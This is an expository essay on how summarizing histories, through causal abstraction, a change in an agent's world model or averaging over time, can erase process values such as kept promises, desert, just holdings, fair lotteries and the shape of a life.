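# Keeping process values when histories are summarized over time

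## Histories, causal models and summaries

Process values concern how things came about. Whether somebody kept a promise, earned a reward or followed a fair procedure depends on what happened along the way, and the final state may not determine it. When a shorter record replaces a detailed one, two histories that differ in a process value can end up with the same description. Scientists shorten records when they build causal models, planners when they reason in months instead of minutes, and AI agents when they condense the logs of their own work.

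Even a small loan can produce the problem. Ann has 500 and Ben has 300. Ben borrows 100 from Ann and promises to repay it by day 30, which leaves each of them with 400. In the repayment history, Ben repays Ann on day 20. In the windfall history, he never repays her, but she receives an unrelated windfall of 100 and he loses 100 by accident. In both histories, Ann has 500 and Ben has 300 on day 30, but Ben keeps his promise only in the repayment history.

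A *history*, or trajectory, is the full sequence of states, actions and events up to some time. Formal definitions vary a little. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) defines it as a sequence of alternating states and actions that begins and ends with a state, while *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) pairs each action with what the agent observes. The difference can matter. If Ann observes only her bank balance and the windfall arrives on day 20, she observes the same thing in both histories.

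V(h) is the verdict that a value gives on a history h. An *end-state value* gives the same verdict on any two histories that end in the same state. One example is the total wealth of Ann and Ben, which is 800 in both cases. A *process value* can give different verdicts on two histories that end in the same state. In economics, Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. Formal work on games still often defines preferences over final states. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), this does not extend to decisions in general, because in many cases the whole trajectory needs evaluating and some interactions never end. The past can also change what a future is worth. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences that compare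 the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one.

Whether a value counts as a process value or an end-state value depends on how much of the past the state description includes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adopts the convention that every world state contains a complete record of earlier states, so two different histories never end in the same state and every value is trivially an end-state value. In the loan example, the state is just the pair of balances. If it also included a column for unpaid debts, the two histories would have different states on day 30.

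A *summary map* is a rule that sends each history to a shorter description, which several histories may share. The map that keeps only closing balances sends both loan histories to (500, 300). A *fibre* is the set of all histories that a summary map sends to the same description. The fibre of (500, 300) also contains other histories, such as one in which Ben never asks for money and nothing happens for thirty days. This fibre therefore includes a history in which a promise is kept, one in which a promise is broken and one in which no promise is made. A summary preserves a value only if all histories in the same fibre have the same value.

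Fibres are common in ordinary measurement. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give the example of a food scientist who summarizes the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish by its calories, counting four per gram of carbohydrate or protein and nine per gram of fat. Ninety grams of pure carbohydrate and 40 grams of pure fat both come to 360 calories, so they fall into the same fibre. Whether the scientist can safely treat them as the same depends on what they do to the body, which is a causal question.

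### Structural causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that say how each variable arises from its causes and from noise. The noise variables stand for whatever lies outside the model. A two-variable model of the loan has P, the amount Ben repays by day 30, and A, Ann's closing balance:

P = U₁

A = 400 + P + U₂

U₁ covers everything that determines whether Ben pays, and U₂ covers Ann's unrelated gains and losses. The repayment history has U₁ = 100 and U₂ = 0, the windfall history has U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 100, and both give A = 500.

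An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and leaves the other equations as they are. Suppose a court takes 100 from Ben and gives it to Ann. The modeller replaces the equation for P with P = 100 and keeps the equation for A. Given the noise in the windfall history, Ann would then finish with 400 + 100 + 100 = 600. Setting A does not change P, and the equations capture this asymmetry, which a correlation between payments and balances does not. If a bank clerk sets Ann's balance to 500 by hand, the equation for P still holds and Ben pays what he would have paid without the change.

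*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) calls these interventions hard because they replace an equation with a constant. If the noise has a probability distribution, each intervention yields a probability distribution over outcomes. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives each model a set of allowed interventions, which are those that somebody cares about, for instance because they are within that person's control.

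### Causal abstraction

A *causal abstraction* is a coarse causal model that agrees with a detailed one about the effects of a stated set of interventions. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, put the agreement into an equation. It needs two translations. A state map τ turns each outcome of the detailed model into an outcome of the coarse one, and an intervention map ω does the same for interventions. Write D(i) for the distribution of outcomes in the detailed model under intervention i, and C(j) for the distribution in the coarse model under intervention j. The condition is

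τ(D(i)) = C(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing the result (the left side of the equation) must give the same result as summarizing the intervention first and then carrying it out in the coarse model (the right side). Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call their version of this equation the fundamental rule of abstraction, although they find no consensus on which of several related definitions suits which situation. When the detailed model has a variable for every moment, one setting of all its variables is a history, and τ is a summary map in the sense used above.

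Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of a summary that fails the condition. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results on whether raising it was harmful or beneficial. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which makes heart disease more likely, and HDL, which makes it less likely. A diet can raise the total by raising either one, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease, and no coarse model built on the total can satisfy the equation.

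The loan passes the same test. The windfall W and Ben's accidental loss X each get their own variable, and the coarse model keeps only the money that reaches Ann, the money that leaves Ben, and the two balances.

| | Repayment history | Windfall history |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's repayment, P | 100 | 0 |
| Ann's windfall, W | 0 | 100 |
| Ben's accidental loss, X | 0 | 100 |
| Money in for Ann, P + W | 100 | 100 |
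| Money out for Ben, P + X | 100 | 100 |
| Ann's closing balance | 500 | 500 |
| Ben's closing balance | 300 | 300 |
| The promise | kept | broken |

Let the allowed interventions be those that set P, W and X together. Setting them to 100, 0 and 0 and then summarizing gives 100 in, 100 out, and balances of 500 and 300. Setting "money in" and "money out" to 100 directly in the coarse model gives the same balances. The results match for any three numbers, so the coarse model is an exact abstraction. However, it no longer represents the promise, because the two columns differ in the last row but agree on everything the coarse model keeps.

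The result depends on which interventions are allowed. If the court could set P alone, the windfall would still be left to chance, "money in" would have no fixed value, and no intervention in the coarse model would correspond to setting P. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. Their coarse model keeps the vote totals of three groups and the name of the winner, and it is exact as long as only interventions on the advertisements are allowed. It has no counterpart to setting voter 3's vote, so it may suit a campaign manager but can't be used to work out what bribing voter 3 would have done.

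One could try to protect the promise by representing it with a variable K, which is 1 if Ben repays on time and 0 otherwise. The coarse model may include K and still satisfy the equation, but it may also omit K, because Rubenstein and colleagues prove that deleting a variable with no effects on the others always yields an exact transformation. K might have effects, for example if Ann refuses Ben a second loan because he broke his word. But they also prove that, in a model without causal loops, even a variable with effects can be deleted if no allowed intervention sets it. They prove exactness for certain processes whose summary keeps only the final equilibrium, and later work uses variables that average over time.

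The consistency condition covers effects but not value. That is acceptable in a theory of causal explanation, but it makes causal consistency weak evidence that a summary preserves what people care about. Better measurement does not solve this problem. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) ran more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems, each with an accepted explanation and some deliberately broken versions of it. Only causal metrics reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when they also intervened on the variables that the explanation leaves out to see whether anything else changed. If K has no effects, an explanation that leaves it out would pass that check, because setting K by hand changes nobody's balance. The metric's result would be correct, since K is causally idle.

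Even when value is assigned to an explicit variable, a coarse model can preserve the effects of actions but change which action is best. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, study an agent that repeatedly picks an action and collects a reward, with a detailed and a coarse model of the same problem. They prove that an exact abstraction can map the best action in the detailed model to one that is not the best in the coarse model. One of their counterexamples uses a symmetric mechanism. For illustration, suppose treatment 1 leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.8, treatment 0 leads to it with probability 0.2, and the map to the coarse model swaps the labels of both treatments and both outcomes. Every distribution still matches, but treatment 1, the best choice in the detailed model, becomes treatment 0, which is the worse choice if the coarse model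 still rewards outcome 1.

Their remedy is an extra condition about reward. The best action stays best if the consistency error plus a measure of how far summarizing shifts the reward distribution is at most half the gap between the best action and the next best. A process value needs its own extra condition.

Exact abstractions are rare in practice. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, attribute this partly to the nature of abstraction, which disregards minor differences and often loses information. Beckers and Halpern concede that what counts as minor is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder" and may depend on the application. For a bank that forecasts balances, the source of Ann's 100 is a minor difference, but it might matter more to Ann.

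### When an agent changes its world model

A modeller who chooses a summary can ask beforehand what it will lose, but when an agent replaces its own model of the world while running, its goal may no longer refer to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. If a programmer defines the agent's utility function on the states of one ontology, the function may be undefined when the agent adopts another. De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of holding a region at a certain temperature, specified through the movement of atoms. A quantum model may contain no atoms as the agent knew them, and the agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal.

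De Blanc proposes a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, so that the old utility function can be applied to the result. A search procedure chooses φ, along with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other's transitions and sensor readings as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then discovers that it has five. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the middle cell about evenly between the old model's two inner cells, so the translated goal was still the right end.

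It helped that the right end has its own sensor reading. The criterion for φ, like the consistency condition, is predictive, and closing balances don't show whether a promise was kept. If an agent that used to track payments moves to a model with only closing balances, and its old histories are treated as the old states, φ has to map (500, 300) to a probability distribution over the histories that end with those balances. If a kept promise counts 1 and a broken one 0, and φ gives the histories with kept promises a total probability of 0.9, the translated value is 0.9 for both the repayment history and the windfall history.

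*Embedded Agency* (2019) observes, more hopefully, that human values are not defined at the lowest level of description, so people can keep them when their knowledge of that level changes radically. People who learn quantum mechanics, for example, still care about keeping promises. It is less clear that promise-keeping would survive a change of time scale, because a promise and its fulfilment can be weeks apart and a model with monthly steps may not represent either. De Blanc lists time steps of different sizes among the problems left for others to solve.

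## Testing whether a value depends on the history: promises, desert and fair procedures

We can protect a process value in a summary only if we first recognize it as one. This can be hard because events that matter usually also affect the present. If Ben breaks his promise, Ann may have a grievance, a note in her diary and a lower opinion of him. Someone who objects to the windfall history may object to the breach itself or only to these after-effects.

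Two tests help show whether a value depends on the history. In the *same-end test*, we compare two histories that end in the same state and check whether the verdict differs. In the *trace test*, we also hold fixed every present trace of the past, such as memories, records and reputations, and check whether the difference remains.

The two loan histories already show a difference on the same-end test. For the trace test, suppose that in the windfall history Ann mistakes the windfall for Ben's repayment, Ben forgets both his accident and the debt, and the bank keeps no record of who sent the money. In both histories, everyone believes on day 30 that Ben has repaid. Ann trusts Ben equally in both, so someone who cares only about trust has no remaining objection. Someone who still thinks Ann is owed 100 in the windfall history has a value that depends on the past itself.

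The answer affects how one builds the summary. If the difference disappears, a richer description of the present is enough, and a modeller could add a measure of Ann's trust on day 30. If it remains, somebody must record the event when it happens, because the final state may not reveal it. That record would be one more trace, but only as evidence of the event, since someone can forge a receipt without repaying the loan.

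The trace test's results deserve some caution because it is a thought experiment. Real events rarely vanish as completely as they do in the test, and people who judge such cases may still imagine that the truth will come out. The test seems more useful for sorting someone's reasons than for proving that those reasons are good.

### Promises

Utilitarians in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham judge an act by the pleasure and pain it produces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, they tend to count only what the act causes, and whether the act keeps a promise is not something it causes. They can still care about promises, because breaking them causes disappointment and makes people less willing to lend. But past events have these effects only through the traces they leave in the present. If two histories leave the same traces, they also have the same prospects,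 and a utilitarian of this kind has no reason to prefer either.

W. D. Ross disagreed, arguing in 1930 that, by common sense, it is wrong to break a promise even when doing so would produce just as much good as keeping it. On his view, the difference between the loan histories remains under the trace test.

Promises also affect what someone should do next. On day 10, Ben has 400 whether he borrowed or earned the last 100, but he has to repay 100 by day 30 only if he borrowed it. A summary made on day 10 must therefore include the open obligation's amount, creditor and deadline, but it can omit the conversation in which Ben asked for the money. An obligation has only a few statuses (open, kept, broken or released), so a finite-state machine can track it.

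### Desert

Roughly, someone deserves a reward if it fits what they have done or what they are like. In *Adjusting utility for justice*, Feldman (1995) used desert to answer the common objection that utilitarianism ignores who gets the benefits. In comments on a later printing of the essay, Feldman (2012) describes a world of Haves, who have always enjoyed large amounts of pleasure, and Have Nots. If a new benefit would bring the Haves slightly more pleasure than it would bring the Have Nots, an act utilitarian must give it to the Haves, however much they have already had. Feldman's alternative, justice-adjusted hedonism, makes the value of a pleasure depend on its amount and on whether the person deserves it.

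Two histories with the same final holdings can differ in how closely people get what they deserve. Ann and Ben pick 100 kilos of fruit and earn 100, of which Ann receives 80 and Ben 20. Suppose each deserves 1 per kilo picked, and define the misfit as the sum of the gaps between what each person receives and deserves. If Ann picked 80 kilos and Ben 20, the misfit is 0. If Ben picked 80 and Ann 20, each gap is 60 and the misfit is 120. Arrhenius notes in *Desert as Fit* that total utilitarianism ranks equal and unequal distributions of the same amount of well-being as equally good. The misfit measure can rank them differently, but it doesn't always favour equality. A 50–50 split would have a misfit of 60 in either history, which is worse than the 80–20 split if Ann picked 80 kilos. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* reports that Shelly Kagan uses a similar idea of fit to support the view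 that equality has no intrinsic value.

The trace test gives different results for different theories of desert. If everyone forgets who picked the fruit, someone who bases desert on work done will still see a difference between the histories, but someone who bases it on present character won't, because the test holds present character fixed. So whether desert is a process value depends on what it is based on.

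*Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (2009) distinguishes three readings of Feldman's proposal, based on the fit between what people get and what they deserve, on the size of their merit, or on both, and argues that none of them works. Whether or not this objection succeeds, the choice of reading determines which records are needed. The reading based on merit alone requires only a tally of what each person has contributed, while the other two also require a tally of what each person has received, which separates the Haves from the Have Nots.

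A summary can replace separate contributions with their total only if the contributions simply add up. If Ann picks 30 kilos in the morning and 50 in the afternoon, the summary can keep the 80 kilos and drop the times. The total would not be enough for someone who gives extra credit for early sacrifices, or who cares whether the good years of a life come first or last.

### Just holdings and fair procedures

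Robert Nozick argued that whether people justly own something depends on how they came to have it. In an example from Essential Scholars (2023), Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. Jones is not entitled to the car, although someone else with an identical car may be entitled to theirs. Nozick contrasted historical principles with *end-result principles*, also called end-state principles, under which the justice of a distribution depends on its structure and not on how it arose. Under a current time-slice principle, for instance, it depends only on who has what at a given moment.

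Recording balances at more moments doesn't necessarily distinguish the two loan histories. If Ann's windfall and Ben's accident both happen on day 20, the balances in the two histories are the same on all thirty days. A bank that kept all of those balances but no record of transfers couldn't tell whether Ben repaid Ann. On an entitlement view, Ann has a claim to 100 of Ben's 300 in the windfall history but not in the repayment history.

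Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, warns that Nozick's categories are harder to separate than they first appear, and that not every patterned principle is a time-slice principle. A patterned principle distributes goods according to some characteristic. Paying people in proportion to their past work, for example, follows a pattern, but checking it requires looking at the past. A value with a neat formula may therefore still depend on the history.

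Pomona College's *Nozick on Justice* lists the three kinds of principle that decide whether holdings are just. They govern how people first acquire things, transfer them, and rectify violations of the other two kinds. The first two allow the history to be compressed considerably. A register of each object's rightful owner can change the name at each valid transfer and keep no record of earlier owners. After the theft, it would still list Brown as the car's owner, even if someone else was driving it.

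Rectification makes a short register riskier. If an old transfer was fraudulent, the current entry is wrong, and a register without earlier entries lacks the information needed to correct it. Nozick left the details of rectification open, so his theory does not settle how long to keep earlier entries. A short register is safe only to the extent that the checks at each transfer were reliable.

John Rawls distinguishes kinds of procedural justice. In the definitions that the University of Arkansas reproduces, *perfect procedural justice* has an independent criterion for a fair result and a procedure that is sure to achieve it. The usual example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. If equal slices are all that matters, two histories that end with equal slices get the same verdict, whoever cut the cake. Equality is then an end-state value, and the procedure is only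 a means to it.

*Imperfect procedural justice* also has an independent criterion, but no feasible procedure is sure to meet it. In a criminal trial, the right result is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. This criterion is independent of the trial but still depends on the past, because guilt depends on what the defendant did. Two histories can end with the same man in the same cell after the same hearing, even though he committed the crime in only one of them. The trace test does not remove this difference. A summary that recorded every step of the trial might contain good evidence of whether he committed the crime, but it would not contain the fact itself, which determines whether the verdict was right.

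*Pure procedural justice* has no criterion for a fair result apart from the procedure, so any result is fair if people properly followed a fair procedure. A lottery is the standard example. If Carla wins an honest draw in one history and a rigged draw in another, the final holdings are the same, but her prize is fair only in the first history. Hiding every sign of the rigging would not make the second prize fair. The order of the steps can matter as much as whether they happened. Selling tickets and then drawing a number is a lottery, but drawing the number and then selling the winning ticket to a friend is fraud. A list of completed steps without their order would not distinguish the two.

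### A coin toss between equal claimants

Lotteries also raise a problem for expected utility theory, which ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Peter Diamond posed the problem in 1967. In the version given in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2025), an impartial official has one indivisible good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie, who have equal claims to it. The official can choose one of them directly or toss a fair coin. Many people prefer the toss because it gives both of them a chance.

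If the official counts only who ends up with the good, the toss cannot be better. Let u be the value of Robbie having it, which is also the value of Bobbie having it. The expected value of the toss is

½u + ½u = u,

the same as for either direct gift. One can reach this conclusion without averaging. Whichever way the coin lands, the result is as good as a direct gift, so a principle called state dominance implies that the toss is as good as a direct gift overall.

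Bradley and Stefánsson attribute the difference between the toss and a direct gift to Robbie's and Bobbie's chances of getting the good. If we list Robbie's chance first, the direct gifts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the toss is (½, ½). They suggest that a half-chance of a good may be worth more than half as much as the good itself. For example, if a chance p is worth √p, a direct gift scores 1 + 0 = 1 and the toss scores √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41. They regard this preference for the toss as rationally permissible but not required. That seems right, since nothing in the case shows that an official who cares only about who benefits is making a mistake.

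A record of who received the good would not show whether there was a toss. "Bobbie has it" is true whether Bobbie received it as a direct gift or won it in a toss, but someone who values fair chances judges these histories differently. The trace test separates two reasons for tossing. One is to help Robbie accept the result, which depends on his present belief that there was a toss, so a convincing lie would work as well. The other is to give him a real chance, which a lie would not do.

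Mark Machina's 1989 version shows that the decision-maker needs this information too. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) retells it. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. She tosses the coin and her daughter Abby wins. Her son then points out that, by her own preferences, she would do better to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

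Her son's argument is hard to answer if she considers only the present and the future. She has one treat and two equally deserving children, as she did before the toss. If tossing was better than simply giving the treat to one of them then, it is better now, and it will still be better after the next toss. A mother who always followed this reasoning would never hand over the treat. If she agreed to toss again once, and only when her son lost, Abby would need to win twice. Abby's chance would fall to ½ × ½ = ¼, and the procedure would no longer be fair.

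The mother can avoid this by remembering one thing, which has three possible values: no toss yet, Abby won, or her brother won. She doesn't need to remember which coin she used or how high it went. But if she remembered only that she had tossed a coin, she would know that she must not toss again without knowing whom to give the treat to.

Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, show that the problem is general. In decision theory, "consequentialism" (which differs from the moral theory of the same name) means judging each branch of a decision as if the branches that did not happen had never existed. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan one made at the start. Trautmann and Wakker argue that anyone whose concern for a fair process differs from a concern for fair outcomes must give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. The mother gives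 up consequentialism and keeps her plan, which theorists call resolute choice. In another of their examples, a person who receives nothing accepts the result because she had an equal chance of receiving everything.

Not everyone behaves like the mother. Andreoni and colleagues describe a lottery with twenty tickets and one prize. Household A already holds the ten red tickets, and a subject divides the ten blue ones between household A and household B. Most people give all ten to B, so that each household has a 50% chance. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most prefer to split the blue tickets equally. That gives the households even odds from then on, but over the whole process A wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This switch was the most common pattern in their laboratory experiment, and it did not fade with experience.

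One explanation, that the subjects are inconsistent and would like to bind themselves in advance, has mixed support. About 40% strictly preferred commitment and about 30% preferred flexibility, but the subjects most prone to switch disproportionately wanted to keep their options open, and the researchers suspect that many of the others chose commitment to avoid entering their preferences twice. When subjects had to specify a full plan beforehand, many gave the blue tickets to B and added an instruction to split them if a blue ticket won. This suggests that many people want each act to be fair when they perform it and do not try to equalize the odds over the whole process.

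These people care more about the odds at the moment of each allocation than about the chances a household had earlier. Unlike the mother, who needs to remember the earlier toss, they can make a new decision without knowing what came before. A reviewer judging their past allocations would still need to know the odds at each one. A modeller therefore can't work out what to store from the word "fairness" alone.

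### Writing the past into the outcome

Consequentialism is the moral theory that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best. Its defenders can accept everything said so far about promises and tosses and reply that the broken promise is part of the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now standard to let an outcome include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. In the loan example, the outcomes become (500, 300, kept) and (500, 300, broken). If their value is total wealth minus 50 for a breach, they score 800 and 750. In Diamond's case, consequentialists can likewise describe an outcome as "Bobbie has the good after a fair toss".

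Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe for putting any moral theory in consequentialist form: take the features of an action that the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory bans promise-breaking absolutely, the badness of a breach takes priority over everything else, so no amount of money could make up for it. Brown names Dreier, Jennie Louise and Douglas Portmore as philosophers who hold that every moral theory can take this form, or something close to it. Portmore wants to keep what is attractive about consequentialism without its unwelcome verdicts, while Dreier and Louise use the recipe to argue that the line between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. Seth Lazar uses the translation for a practical purpose, to apply decision theory to duties under uncertainty.

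Critics answer that the recipe reverses the explanation. Ross and E. F. Carritt held that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking it was wrong. This is a serious objection to consequentialism as an account of why acts are wrong, but it makes little difference to what a summary should record, because both sides need to know whether Ben paid.

Brown himself objects that some theories do not fit the recipe. He requires a consequentialist theory to rank all possible worlds in a single order and to permit exactly the best of those available. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions together: the ranking must be the same for every agent, every choice must include at least one permissible option, and if one option is wrong and another is right in some choice, the first must be wrong in every choice where the second is available. Each condition rules out some familiar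 views.

A ban on breaking one's own promises conflicts with the requirement that everyone rank outcomes the same way. In the Encyclopedia's example, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, yet common sense forbids Abe to break his. Many consequentialists answer that Abe should rank the outcomes differently from a bystander because he has a special responsibility for his own promises. Brown replies that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximize. Whether this objection defeats the strategy depends on how broadly one thinks "consequentialism" should be defined.

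Absolute prohibitions can violate the requirement that at least one option always be permissible. If Ben has promised his last 100 to each of two people and may never break a promise, everything he can do is wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many options always has a best one. Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible, while Martin Peterson tries to accommodate the dilemmas with a cyclical ranking.

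The condition about available options rules out views that permit any option that is good enough. Brown considers a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options yield 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the option with 80 is wrong. If an option with 60 replaces the one with 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the option with 80 becomes right, although the option with 100 is still available. No fixed ranking of the options gives both verdicts.

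None of these limits is about history itself. Brown's outcomes are entire possible worlds, so they already include every promise anyone has made. The consequentialist can therefore describe the loan correctly, but only by including part of the history in the outcome. A summary cannot hold an entire world, so someone has to decide which part to keep. The outcome could record that Ben paid, that he paid on time, that he paid without a reminder, or that he borrowed from his sister to do it. Dreier's recipe starts from the features that a moral theory treats as relevant, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what those features are.

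Brown's examples show details that are easy to miss. To judge Abe by the common-sense rule, the record must show who broke each promise, because judging by the number of breaches alone would lead to the wrong act. To apply the 80% rule, the record must include the best available alternative, because a well-being of 80 is acceptable in one of the choices but not in the other. Logs often omit the options that weren't taken.

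For the simplest version of each value, the minimum looks roughly like this:

| Value | What the summary must retain | What it can usually drop |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises | Open obligations, with debtor, creditor, content and deadline; the status of closed ones (kept, broken or released) | How the parties came to agree |
| Desert based on work | A tally of each person's contributions and, if fit matters, of what each has received | The dates and order of contributions |
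| Just holdings | The rightful owner of each object and any claims that still need rectifying | Earlier owners, if the checks on past transfers were reliable |
| Correct criminal verdicts | What the defendant did, or the best evidence of it | Steps of the trial that have no bearing on guilt |
| Pure procedural justice | The fact and order of the required steps | Details that the rules leave open |
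| A fair chance at an indivisible good | That a fair toss took place, and who won | Which coin it was |

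## Narrative value and the shape of a life

Once a promise's deadline passes, anyone who knows the facts can record the promise as kept or broken. The value of a person's life may remain undetermined much longer, because later events might change what earlier ones contributed to it.

Philosophers distinguish *momentary well-being*, which is how well someone is doing at a given time, from *lifetime well-being*, which is how well the whole life goes for that person. On the *additive view*, lifetime well-being is the sum of momentary well-being. If one person's levels in youth, middle age and old age are 2, 4 and 6, and another's are 6, 4 and 2, both sums are 12, so on this view the two lives are equally good.

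Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argued against the additive view with two lives that have equal sums. One begins with a deprived childhood and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Velleman thinks most people would judge the rising life to be better. He doesn't insist that they are right. The additive view implies that nobody could have a reason to prefer either life, so he only needs the preference to be reasonable.

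He adds that on the additive view, fifteen happy years would be like money in the bank, permanently raising the lowest total the life could end with. Readers of a biography, he says, don't keep such a tally after the first few chapters. This argument seems weaker, because a defender of the additive view can accept that a happy childhood is a permanent gain, as many parents presumably hope it is.

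### Time order and relations between events

The preference for the rising life has two possible explanations. One is that the timing of well-being matters, so good years count for more if they come late or follow bad ones. The other is that relations between events matter, for example whether an effort succeeded or whether something later redeemed a loss.

Michael Slote, whose work Velleman builds on, compared a politician who gains power after years without it with one who has the same success young and then loses it. Slote thought we favor the first career because we prefer goods that come late. Velleman doubts this. He suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about his life wouldn't care whether he had ten successful years in his thirties or his fifties. The politician would care if he learned that the late success would complete a slow rise and the early one would come before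 a sudden fall.

Velleman then keeps the time order fixed and changes only how the events relate to each other. The politician's years of struggle could end with an election victory or with a winning lottery ticket and early retirement. His well-being might rise by the same amount at the same moment in either case, but only the victory would be a reward for the struggle.

His marriage example works the same way. In one life, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows immediately. In the other, the couple work through the troubled years and become happy together. Suppose both lives have a level of 2 in the first decade and 6 in the second. Velleman still thinks the second life may be better, because its bad years became the foundation of its happiness, while the divorced person regards them as a dead loss.

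Velleman prefers the ending that rewards the effort even when both endings satisfy the person's desires equally. He supposes that in both lives the person also had an equally strong wish to start afresh with someone else, so each ending fulfils one desire and frustrates the other. This is his answer to the objection that the divorced person simply has an unfulfilled desire to make the first marriage work.

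On his account, the later happiness changes what the bad years contribute to the life as a whole, but not how bad they were at the time. He concludes that no formula could calculate a life's value from its levels of well-being, even if it took their order into account. John Bigelow and two co-authors held, by contrast, that two people with the same level of well-being at every moment must have equally good lives.

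### What a record of levels can show

If only time order matters, a running total is not enough, but a slightly longer record may be. Guy Fletcher argues that well-being at the end of a life counts for more than at any other point. If it counts double, the rising life scores 2 + 4 + 12 = 18 and the falling one 6 + 4 + 4 = 14, and we need to record only the total and the latest level. Joshua Glasgow holds that gains in well-being are good in themselves and losses bad. If we add the net change to the total, the scores are 12 + 4 = 16 and 12 − 4 = 8, and we also need to record the first level.

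Averages can destroy information about whether a life is getting better or worse. Suppose someone's well-being over the three ten-day stretches of a month is 2, 4 and 6. The average is 4, as it would be for 6, 4 and 2 or for a steady 4. A year of months that each rise from 2 to 6 therefore has the same twelve averages as a year of months that each fall from 6 to 2, and nobody can later distinguish the two years from the averages alone.

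Whether this loss matters depends on whether short arcs matter. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) compares two weekends. In one, he enjoys a football game on Friday, drinks too much and spends the rest of the weekend recovering. In the other, he starts with a hangover and enjoys a game on Sunday. The highs and lows are equal, and he sees no reason to prefer the weekend that improves. But if later goods count for more, or if gains are good in themselves, the improving weekend must be better, and Glasgow accepts that result.

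Dorsey's own explanation is that a rising shape is an imperfect sign of something valuable, usually a long-term project that succeeded. John Riggins, an American football player, had his greatest success at 33, while Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies. Dorsey thinks McKeon's later peak is no reason to favour his life, because each man's peak came at a time that suited his project. He also imagines two people who spend their whole lives connected to machines that give them only pleasure, which rises over time for one and falls for the other. He thinks the direction makes no difference in this case, because neither life involves a project.

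If Dorsey is right, a summary that records the slope of a life but not its projects keeps only indirect evidence of what matters. A monthly average might safely leave out a hangover, but it might do harm by leaving out that someone finished ten years' work that month.

Defenders of the additive view try to explain why we prefer a rising life without giving its shape any value. Fred Feldman suggests that we may secretly credit the person with extra pleasure from watching life improve, or that we admire a kind of beauty in the life, which is different from its being good for the person. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* offers another explanation, using two versions of Benjamin Button, the fictional man who ages backwards. One's life goes through levels of 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the other's goes through the same levels in reverse, so both total 52. At any moment, the Button whose life is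 rising has better things ahead of him and worse things behind him. We can reasonably want both without caring about the slope. If the other Button's fortunes turned halfway through, he would also have better things ahead, although his life would be shaped like a V.

This explanation works well against time order, but it doesn't account for the marriage example, where the two lives have the same levels ahead and behind at every moment. Feldman's suggestion about beauty could explain both cases, and it is hard to refute by appealing to intuitions because the dispute is about what those intuitions respond to. The additive approach still has defenders. Hersch and Weltman, in *A new well-being atomism*, build a life's value from its moments, and Cahn and Vitrano, in *The Trajectory of a Life*, dispute a popular ethics textbook's claim that an improving life is better.

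### Which effort led to which success

Velleman gives examples of good life stories but no general theory of them. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, proposes one. He holds that a life goes better, other things being equal, when its events contribute to deserved success in worthwhile goals. What matters is how the events are actually related, whatever story the person tells about them. He defines the narrative value of an event as a product of three factors:

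narrative value = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × degree to which the person deserves success

The person may adopt the goals only later. The second factor keeps a life of successfully counting blades of grass from scoring highly. The third depends on how much people use their own abilities, so a rice crop that grows mostly by luck adds little to the farmer's story. The narrative value of a life is the sum of the values of its events. Kauppinen admits that there is no procedure for measuring the factors and offers the formula as a guide for comparing lives.

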